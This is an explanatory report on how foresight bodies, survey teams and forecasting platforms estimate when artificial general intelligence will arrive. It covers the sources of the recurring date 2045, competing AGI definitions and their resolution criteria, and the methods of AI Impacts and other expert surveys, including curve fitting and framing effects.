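# Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence to 2045: How Foresight Bodies Estimate Its Arrival and Effects

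## What these studies are and why they keep naming 2045

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive work. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Government offices, research institutes, survey teams and forecasting panels now publish dates for AGI and accounts of what would follow, because planners have to make decisions today that will still bind them if AGI arrives.

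RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of an American policy research institute, is a typical producer of these studies. With the Centre for Future Generations, a futures institute, it asked how soon AGI might emerge, how it could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is ready. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". Other studies use stricter or looser definitions, so a forecast date means little without the definition behind it.

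### Four kinds of statement about the future

Most texts that name a future year are not forecasts. A study might, for example, describe a hospital pharmacy that runs without pharmacists in 2045 without predicting that one will exist by then.

A forecast gives a probability, or a range of dates, for an event described precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. For example, a forecast might read, "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2040 at least one French hospital will have run its pharmacy for a full year with no pharmacist on duty." Forecasters call the written rules for checking a forecast its resolution criteria.

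A scenario on the same subject might read: "It is 2040. The last pharmacist left two years ago. Tonight a software fault changes the doses of forty patients, and nobody on the ward knows how to check them by hand." The scenario has no probability attached, and its writer need not think it likely. It is meant to make the hospital's managers ask whether their plans would work in such a situation. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five such scenarios about AI, including one in which capabilities stop improving.

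A trend report would be less precise: "Dispensing is becoming more automated, and by 2040 machines are likely to do most of it." This gives a direction and a vague probability ("likely"), but no threshold. A personal prediction is one person's view, such as an engineer's claim that "Pharmacies will run themselves by 2035; I have followed the price of robots for thirty years." The engineer may be right, but nobody has combined this view with other people's, and such predictions often come without a numerical probability.

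The U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* (2016) contains this trend statement: "By 2045, robots and autonomous systems are likely to be commonplace." It doesn't specify where they will be commonplace or what they will do, so two honest people could disagree in 2045 about whether it had come true. I don't think this vagueness is much of a fault in a document meant to start a discussion about research spending, but it becomes one when somebody quotes the sentence as a forecast.

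In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models under human direction and review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack while still disputing its probability. The advice is sensible for planners, but it doesn't help anyone find out which forecasters to trust. The researchers separately call for independent tests of the models behind the forecasts.

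### Reading a probability distribution over dates

A careful forecaster who is asked when something will happen gives a probability distribution over all the possible dates rather than a single year. The easiest way to write one down is cumulatively, as the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Here is an invented forecast for AGI, made at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived |
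|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2041 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2090 | 90% |

The forecaster's median is 2041, meaning they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. They give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2090, so an 80% chance of arriving between those years. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

The range is lopsided, with 11 years between the 10% point and the median but 49 years between the median and the 90% point. AGI forecasts can easily take this shape because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed almost indefinitely.

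This forecaster considers the early 2030s the most likely time for AGI, even though the median is 2041. The cumulative probability rises by 20 points in the five years after 2030, or four points a year. It then rises by a little over three points a year until 2041, and by only about 1.3 points a year from 2041 to 2060. A newspaper that printed "AGI expected in 2041" would be reporting a year to which the forecaster gives about a 3% chance.

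The median can also move later just because time passes without AGI arriving, even if the forecaster's views haven't changed. Suppose 2035 ends and AGI has not arrived. The forecaster had assigned a 30% probability to arrival by then, so 70 percentage points remain. The new median is the date that splits those 70 points in half, which is where the original table would reach 65%. Drawing a straight line between the table's entries for 2041 and 2060 puts that date at about 2052, eleven years after the original median.

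The number that matters depends on the decision. Someone planning a training programme that ends in 2035, for example, needs the 30% figure and can largely ignore the median.

### Who produces them, and for what

- Defence and science ministries, and alliances such as NATO, write trend reports to give long-term planners a shared picture of the future.
- Futures institutes write scenarios for testing policies; the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* runs from a new AI winter (a collapse of progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion.
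- Policy research institutes advise governments and borrow any method that suits; for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, staff surveyed 447 strategists and foresight practitioners about the next ten years.
- Academic survey teams question AI researchers, to learn what the field itself expects.
- Forecasting panels and open platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities on precisely worded questions, so that events can eventually prove them good or bad.
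- Companies that build AI forecast in order to plan their own research and spending, and their leaders' dates reach investors and governments too.

Forecasts from the leaders of AI laboratories need some care. Sarma and colleagues count leaders of the top laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years, but they also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Both positions seem right to me, because these leaders know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell and money to raise.

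### Where 2045 comes from

The year turns up so often in this literature that it can look like a consensus. It has three separate sources.

The best-known forecaster to name 2045 is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. On the website for his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he sets 2045 as the date of the singularity, which he describes as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He writes that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He dates AGI separately. In the Science Friday interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says that in 1999 he predicted AGI by 2029, and he stands by both years.

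The 2045 date comes from arithmetic about computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computation, or a billion lots of $1,000. A year's purchases therefore add at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
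3. All living human brains together run at about 10²⁶ computations per second, so one year's new hardware matches them.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. At the same spending, a year's purchases come to 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

AI Impacts questions why the transformation should wait for step 4. If it comes from machines outgrowing human brains, the early 2030s look like the natural date, and the billionfold mark is at best an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened.

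The growth rate is also a problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between 2032 and 2045 requires one about every five months. The price record that Kurzweil gave Science Friday shows much slower growth. He put computing at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion 81 years later, with steady exponential growth in between, or one doubling every year and a half. At that pace, thirty doublings take 45 years and end in the late 2070s. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would therefore require growth to speed up a great deal, but the graph Kurzweil described in the interview is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate.

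Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, though the description of it has changed. According to the publisher's summary, he predicts that by then people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

Official trend reports get to 2045 by adding a round number to the current year. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD identifies future strategic trends* (2014) announced a British study with a 30-year outlook, "out to 2045". The U.S. Army also looked 30 years ahead in 2016. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* takes a 20-year outlook. The end year changes between editions because the starting year does, not because anyone revised a forecast of when something would happen. NATO's previous edition ended in 2043, the U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends*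 (2017) ends in 2047, and the latest edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* runs to 2055.

A planning horizon is how far ahead the planners chose to look, not a predicted date. These publications do make claims about 2045, however. *Horizon Scanning* (2014), a UK government blog post on the British study, says unmanned systems are likely to be as ubiquitous by then as computers were in 2014. That claim is about robots and autonomous machines and gives no date for AGI. The NATO Science and Technology Organization gives no year for AGI either, saying only that its effects on research would be even more revolutionary than those of generative AI if somebody develops it. The official reports also draw on one another. The U.S. Army synthesised 32 earlier publications and named the UK ministry among the forecasters whose insights it wanted to use.

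In the third source, surveys, experts do estimate when something close to AGI will arrive. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. Four smaller polls in 2012 and 2013 had put the date by which human-level AI was 50% likely between 2040 and 2050. But the 2047 date depends partly on when and how researchers were asked. The large survey's median was 2060 only a year earlier, and the same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

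These three sources are independent of each other. Kurzweil extrapolated hardware prices, the defence planners added 20 or 30 years to their publication date, and the survey teams took the median of the answers they received. Their agreement on 2045 is almost no evidence for that date, because the planners were not estimating when AGI would arrive, and Kurzweil and the surveyed researchers were dating different events. Estimates from other methods have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s.

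By late 2026 some people in the industry thought even the singularity had begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. AI systems can now pass for people in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges in five-minute text chats took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, for the human 73% of the time. The experiment used a short form of the Turing test, which Kurzweil expected a machine to pass by 2029. AI systems can also carry out software tasks on their own, and researchers track their progress by the length of task they can finish. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines: systems that complete multiweek software projects alone, and AI that automates more than half of AI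 research. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that AI was speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop, and that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

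## Stating what would count as general AI

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely. Forecasters can use a carefully worded definition to find out whether their judgements really differ, but the definition can't remove that difference.

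### From a phrase to an event

Take an invented claim: "By 2035, AI will be able to do accountancy." Two people could bet on it and then spend years arguing over who had won. They could settle a bet on this version:

> By 31 December 2035, somebody will have published a trial in which an AI system on sale to ordinary firms prepared the year-end accounts of 100 randomly chosen small companies without human help. Qualified accountants also prepared accounts for the same companies. Auditors who did not know who had prepared the accounts found no more errors in the system's than in the accountants', and the system cost no more than the accountants. Three named auditors will rule on any dispute. If nobody runs such a trial, the answer is no.

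The longer version covers year-end accounts but not, say, calming a client in trouble with the tax office, so an AI could pass the test and still be useless for part of the job. People who define AGI also have to choose which tasks to include. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter covers only "most economically valuable work".

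The trial compares the AI with qualified accountants rather than the average adult or the country's best accountant. The choice of comparison group can matter more than the list of tasks. METR describes a 2023 scale from Google DeepMind on which "Emerging" AGI matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms every skilled person. The ChatGPT and Gemini of the time already counted as Emerging, so the same scale could support a claim that AGI had arrived or that it was decades away.

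A claim about accountants can ignore physical work because they work at a desk, but a definition of AGI has to either include it or rule it out. That choice can move the forecast date by years because robots lag behind software.

The cost limit excludes demonstrations that nobody would pay to repeat. It also means cheaper chips could bring the event forward without any improvement in what the AI can do.

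The trial measures what the system can do, not whether firms have stopped hiring accountants. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which could come years apart. Some definitions are based only on economic results. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Anyone can check such figures, but they are a poor guide to ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with good advertising, or build AGI and make no profit because it gave the system away.

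Finally, the bettors need a judge and a rule for what happens if the evidence never appears. Without the last sentence of the claim, they would be arguing again over a system that could pass the trial but had never been put through it.

### The definitions in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the wording for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

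Metaculus runs two questions, one about a "weakly general" system and one about the "first general" system. The rules for the "weakly general" system come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early copy of the question whose title still called the event AGI. The rules for the "first general" system come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the other question on the betting site Manifold. The RAND Europe definition comes from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

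| Event | What has to happen | Physical work | Cost limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Included | Cheaper than people | Nobody named |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | For every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" | Included | Cheaper than people | Nobody named |
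| LEAP's AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale beats "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour | More than half of the panel |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A "single unified software system" passes a Turing test, scores 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics and explores all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Excluded | None | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; in a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts |
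| First general AI (Manifold) | A "single unified software system" passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model Ferrari, averages 90% on a broad test of knowledge and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | One model car | None | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote of the author and two AI experts |
| RAND Europe's AGI (Negele and colleagues) | AI systems "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work" | Excluded | None | Nobody named |

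All six events are defined by what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, though LEAP's system must also be for sale. Grace and colleagues explicitly told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage.

Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI, as they define it, will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They give no probability and don't say how to measure "most" cognitive work. It could mean most hours, most wages or most kinds of task. An AI might meet the definition by only one of these measures, so people could not use the definition to settle a bet on whether AGI had arrived.

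Metaculus has the opposite problem, because its tests are concrete enough to judge but may miss what people care about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, calls the Metaculus definition both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most remote jobs might fail because it can't build the model car, while one that passed every test might be no use for most remote jobs, because none of the tests involves long projects or new scientific insight.

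Even concrete rules can differ between copies of the same question. Manifold's version requires the system to score at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test and average 90% overall. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves part of the Metaculus page from March 2026, includes only the average. A system that scored 95% in most subjects and 60% in one would pass only under the Longterm Wiki copy.

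LEAP's definition has a similar discrepancy between its main text and a footnote. The footnote, on the Forecasting Research Institute's page, describes an AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperforms nine in ten professionals but not the best would therefore meet only the main text's definition.

### Why HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart

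The 2023 survey's two medians, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, are hard to reconcile. An electrician's job consists of tasks, and so does every other job. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job better and more cheaply too. For any year *t*, therefore:

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. To be consistent, they should have given full automation at least the same chance by then, but they gave it a 50% chance only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

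The team put different versions of its questions to different random groups, so perhaps no single respondent was inconsistent. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 people's answers and the full-automation date from 774. But random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was far more sceptical by chance.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. If the two phrases mean the same event, they write, the difference looks like an effect of wording. They also offer several more specific possibilities:

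- They asked only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of the others may have allowed for a war or a collapse. For this to explain 69 years, though, a lot of researchers would have to expect a very long interruption.
- Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought hard about the most stubborn job may well give a later date for all jobs.
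- Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. Their own examples count somewhat against this. The category they named most often among the last to be automatable was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.
- They may have dated the year when employers actually replace everyone, despite the instruction about feasibility.

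Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake when they describe the survey's full-automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues had told respondents to leave deployment out. A busy researcher filling in the questionnaire could easily make the same mistake.

The puzzle persisted after the 2023 survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the next round, researchers who answered in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042 and full automation at 2098. The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024 as both dates moved closer. Relative to the year of the survey, however, full automation stayed about four times as far away as HLMI (142 years against 38 in 2022, 93 against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024), so the two answers are no nearer to agreement.

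One way to deal with the gap is to treat both questions as imperfect measures of the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines them into a single estimate, partly because the HLMI figures are far more widely reported than the others. A combined estimate stops people from picking the date they like. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date would not be a forecast of either one. It seems safer to print both figures with the wording of their questions, and to treat 2047 on its own as half of the result.

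### Converting LEAP's 2050 into an ordinary forecast

In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts then dated this event on the assumption that it would happen, and their median year was 2050. It would be wrong to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI comes before 2100, so the overall probability is smaller:

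P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same multiplication works for the other dates that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

| By | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the values in the last column rise in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, they reach 50% in about 2057, which is the ordinary median. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so they put the chance of AGI by 2047 at half of that, or roughly 40%.

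These results are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. An example with three invented forecasters shows how this can cause errors.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 27%. The figures differ because Chloe doubts that AGI will come but expects it early if it does. If she and Ana swapped their answers in the middle column, the overall forecasts would be 90%, 40% and 6%, and their median would match the 40% from multiplying the medians. Real panellists who are confident of AGI probably also tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is unlikely to be wildly wrong. Anyone with the individual answers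 can avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's answers first and then taking the median.

After the conversion, LEAP's experts also appear to expect slower progress than the AI Impacts respondents, although their dates, 2050 and 2047, are close. The AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do everything, including wiring and plumbing. LEAP's experts give only about a 40% chance by 2050 to a less demanding event, which excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person.

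Strictly, LEAP's panellists are forecasting a vote by the panel. Someone who is sure that AGI will exist by 2040 might still answer 2050 because they expect colleagues to take ten years to admit it. Asking people about others' views can encourage honest answers, according to one defence in the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post that criticises a LEAP question about what panellists will say. The vote also settles whether AGI has arrived, whereas the AI Impacts definitions don't specify who decides. However, the result depends on who sits on the panel at the time.

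### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, saturates ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed that the model is AGI.

None of the six definitions in the table mentions ARC-AGI-3, so even a perfect score on it would not satisfy any of them. Under the AI Impacts definitions, Astra fails as long as there is one job that machines can't do better and more cheaply than people. House wiring is a good candidate, since respondents in 2023 thought it would take machines another 17 years to learn. LEAP's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so Astra would not need to do wiring. But Astra's supporters would need evidence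 from every one of those occupations, which puzzles can't provide, and would then need to win the vote.

In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, compared with November 2030 for the first general system. They gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Under the rules, the arrival date is the day somebody first describes the system in public, even if the judges accept it only later. The forecasters were therefore giving about one chance in four that a qualifying system had already appeared. This would be hard to prove, partly because the training data can include no more than nine SAT exams, which outsiders can hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet.

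Under RAND Europe's definition, Astra's supporters and critics could argue indefinitely about the word "most". AI researchers are also split. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, says that 22.3% thought in early October that AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll is small, but it shows that a shared definition helps little when it contains a phrase like "a wide range".

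### Forecasting milestones instead

A sceptic could argue that AGI is too vague to forecast because people will answer with their own idea of it, whatever definition they are given. The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation is good evidence that many of them do. Forecasters usually respond by predicting narrower milestones. For example, AI Futures, a forecasting group, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, which is a claim about programming and not about jobs such as nursing or electrical work.

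Automating AI research is a popular marker of general AI because it could speed up everything else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its work has reached at least the "AI collaborates" level, and reports that, as of November 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour.

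These figures are far easier to track than AGI, but they also need definitions. A company could count code as Claude's even if an engineer planned it and rewrote the difficult parts. The figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort measures how much work the agents did, not how much of it was good. The companies also report their own figures. Forecasters who use them should decide in advance what counts as AI authorship and who will check it.

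Forecasting a milestone may also leave the planner's original question unanswered. A finance ministry working on pensions needs to know when AI could replace accountants, nurses and electricians, and a date for full autonomy inside an AI company would not tell it that. The ministry would still have to ask how long the wider change would take after that milestone, and to do so it would need to define the wider change.

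## Surveying AI researchers

The quickest way to estimate when general AI will arrive is to survey many AI researchers and combine their answers. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and AI Impacts has done it four times since. Each researcher answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers.

### Choosing whom to ask

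Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary with the group of experts surveyed. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, asking for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
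| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People who had attended a conference on AGI were the most likely to reply, and they expected AGI ten years sooner than the most-cited authors did. They also supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which helps explain why the combined median matches that group's median. A high response rate does little to make a survey representative if the people invited already lean one way.

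AI Impacts relies less on its team's judgement of who counts as an expert. It writes to everyone it can find who has recently published at certain academic venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has used six venues.

This rule misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. Those companies publish less and less at the six venues, so the people who have seen the newest systems are the least likely to be invited.

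### Getting them to reply

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team first watches test respondents fill in the questionnaire while saying aloud what they think each question means. It then announces the survey, writes to each researcher individually and sends many reminders. It also pays respondents, and Grace mentions sending $50 each to 2,000 people across many countries.

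The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It didn't mention risk, because that might have made people who worry about AI more likely to take part than people who don't.

Fifteen percent of the researchers replied. Grace defends that figure by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. Her comparison shows that 15% is normal, but the sample could still be biased.

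Respondents can also skip individual questions, but this was rare in the AI Impacts surveys. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, which asked how long it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, was answered by 90%. Critics have said that skipping is a problem in these surveys, but they are mostly mistaken. The team shows many questions to only a random 5–50% of respondents so that it can include more questions, and the small number of answers looks like mass skipping.

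In 2023, Elon University canvassed experts for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, a report that also included a public opinion poll. Of the 328 experts who responded, only 231 answered the question about AGI by 2040. If half of those 231 had called it likely, the share among all 328 could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on the views of the other 97. The question also asked only about 2040, so the canvass has no median date to compare with those from the other surveys.

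### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by fixing the probability ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?") or by fixing the year ("How likely is HLMI within 40 years?"). Someone with settled views would give consistent answers in either format. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one format and uses it throughout to avoid confusion.

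Researchers do not have such settled views. In *Some Survey Results!* (2017), Grace reported that respondents in the 2016 survey who were asked when there would be a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

The size of this gap in years depends on how fast the second group's probability rises after year 40, when it is 20 percentage points short of 50%. At two points a year, it would reach 50% ten years later, and at one point a year, twenty years later. Sarma and colleagues' figure of ten to fifteen years for the effect of reframing would fit a rise of between 1.3 and two points a year. The gap between HLMI and full automation is far larger, at 56 years in the latest survey.

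The survey team responds by continuing to ask in both formats, combining the results and telling readers about the difference. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the wording has also stayed almost the same since 2016. This consistency is a decent defence of the trend, but it doesn't help a planner who wants the date itself. If the format makes everybody's date ten years too late in every round, the change between rounds is still right, but the dates are not.

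Some surveys do not ask when AGI will arrive. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of researchers in one survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed could have expected it in 2030 or in 2300.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Suppose a researcher filled in the survey in December 2024 and gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The survey didn't ask her about 2045, so the survey team estimates her forecast for that year by fitting a curve through her three answers.

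AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, so it can represent someone who thinks HLMI might come soon but could take very much longer. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is:

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds

Here *k* controls the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer tries different values of *k* and *θ*. For each curve, it squares the gap between the curve and each of her three answers, then adds the squares. It keeps the curve with the smallest total.

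| Within | Her answer | Curve with k = 1, θ = 28.9 | Curve with k = 1.6, θ = 15.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 50 years | 90% | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| Sum of squared misses | | 94 | 0.7 |

With *k* set to 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. This describes the researcher's view poorly, because she thinks HLMI is unlikely in the next few years. The curve in the last column is close to the best available. It gives a 53% chance of HLMI by the end of 2045, 21 years after she answered (*t* = 21).

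The choice of curve hardly matters between the dates she was asked about. Her answers rise from 50% to 90% over 30 years, so a straight line adds 1.3 points for the extra year and gives 51%, which is nearly the same result.

It matters much more beyond those dates. The same curve gives her a 98% chance of HLMI by the end of 2100, though none of her answers went past 2074. Every gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so the method cannot represent a researcher who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Someone who answered 5%, 10% and 15% because they think HLMI is probably impossible would appear to expect it very late.

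### Averaging the curves

The team now has one curve per respondent and averages their probabilities for each year. If our researcher gives HLMI a 53% chance of existing by 2045, and two colleagues give it 100% and 10%, the average for that year is (53 + 100 + 10) / 3, or about 54%. The yearly averages form a combined curve, and the survey's headline date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%.

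A few extreme answers can dominate an average of people's dates, although that average would be simpler to calculate. If the most sceptical of the three moved their date for a 50% chance from 2150 to 3000, the average date would jump by 283 years. Their probability for 2045 started at 10%, so it could fall by at most 10 points, which would lower the average probability by about three points. The same problem appears in Müller and Bostrom's results, where the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081.

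In 2023, the combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. That spread could equally come from respondents who are each very uncertain or from confident respondents who disagree, and readers can't tell which from the headline date alone.

### The dates since 2012

The earliest of these surveys defined HLMI more loosely than the other four, so its estimated arrival date isn't strictly comparable with theirs. Portfolio gives the fullest account of the latest.

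| Survey | When researchers answered | Answers analysed | Response rate | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, while Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060. The 10% response rate in the last row counts all 2,052 people who replied to the 19,874 invitations. The team later removed 472 of these respondents because it had invited them by mistake.

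The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between those surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six for the 2023 survey, so some of the change may come from asking different people. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the 2024 survey used the same six venues and the date still moved five years closer.

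The 2042 date comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, which the team published 21 months later, in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also noted the delay. When they answered, the respondents had not seen any system released in 2025 or 2026. A newspaper that wrote in autumn 2026 that AI researchers "now" expect HLMI in 2042 was reporting views almost two years old.

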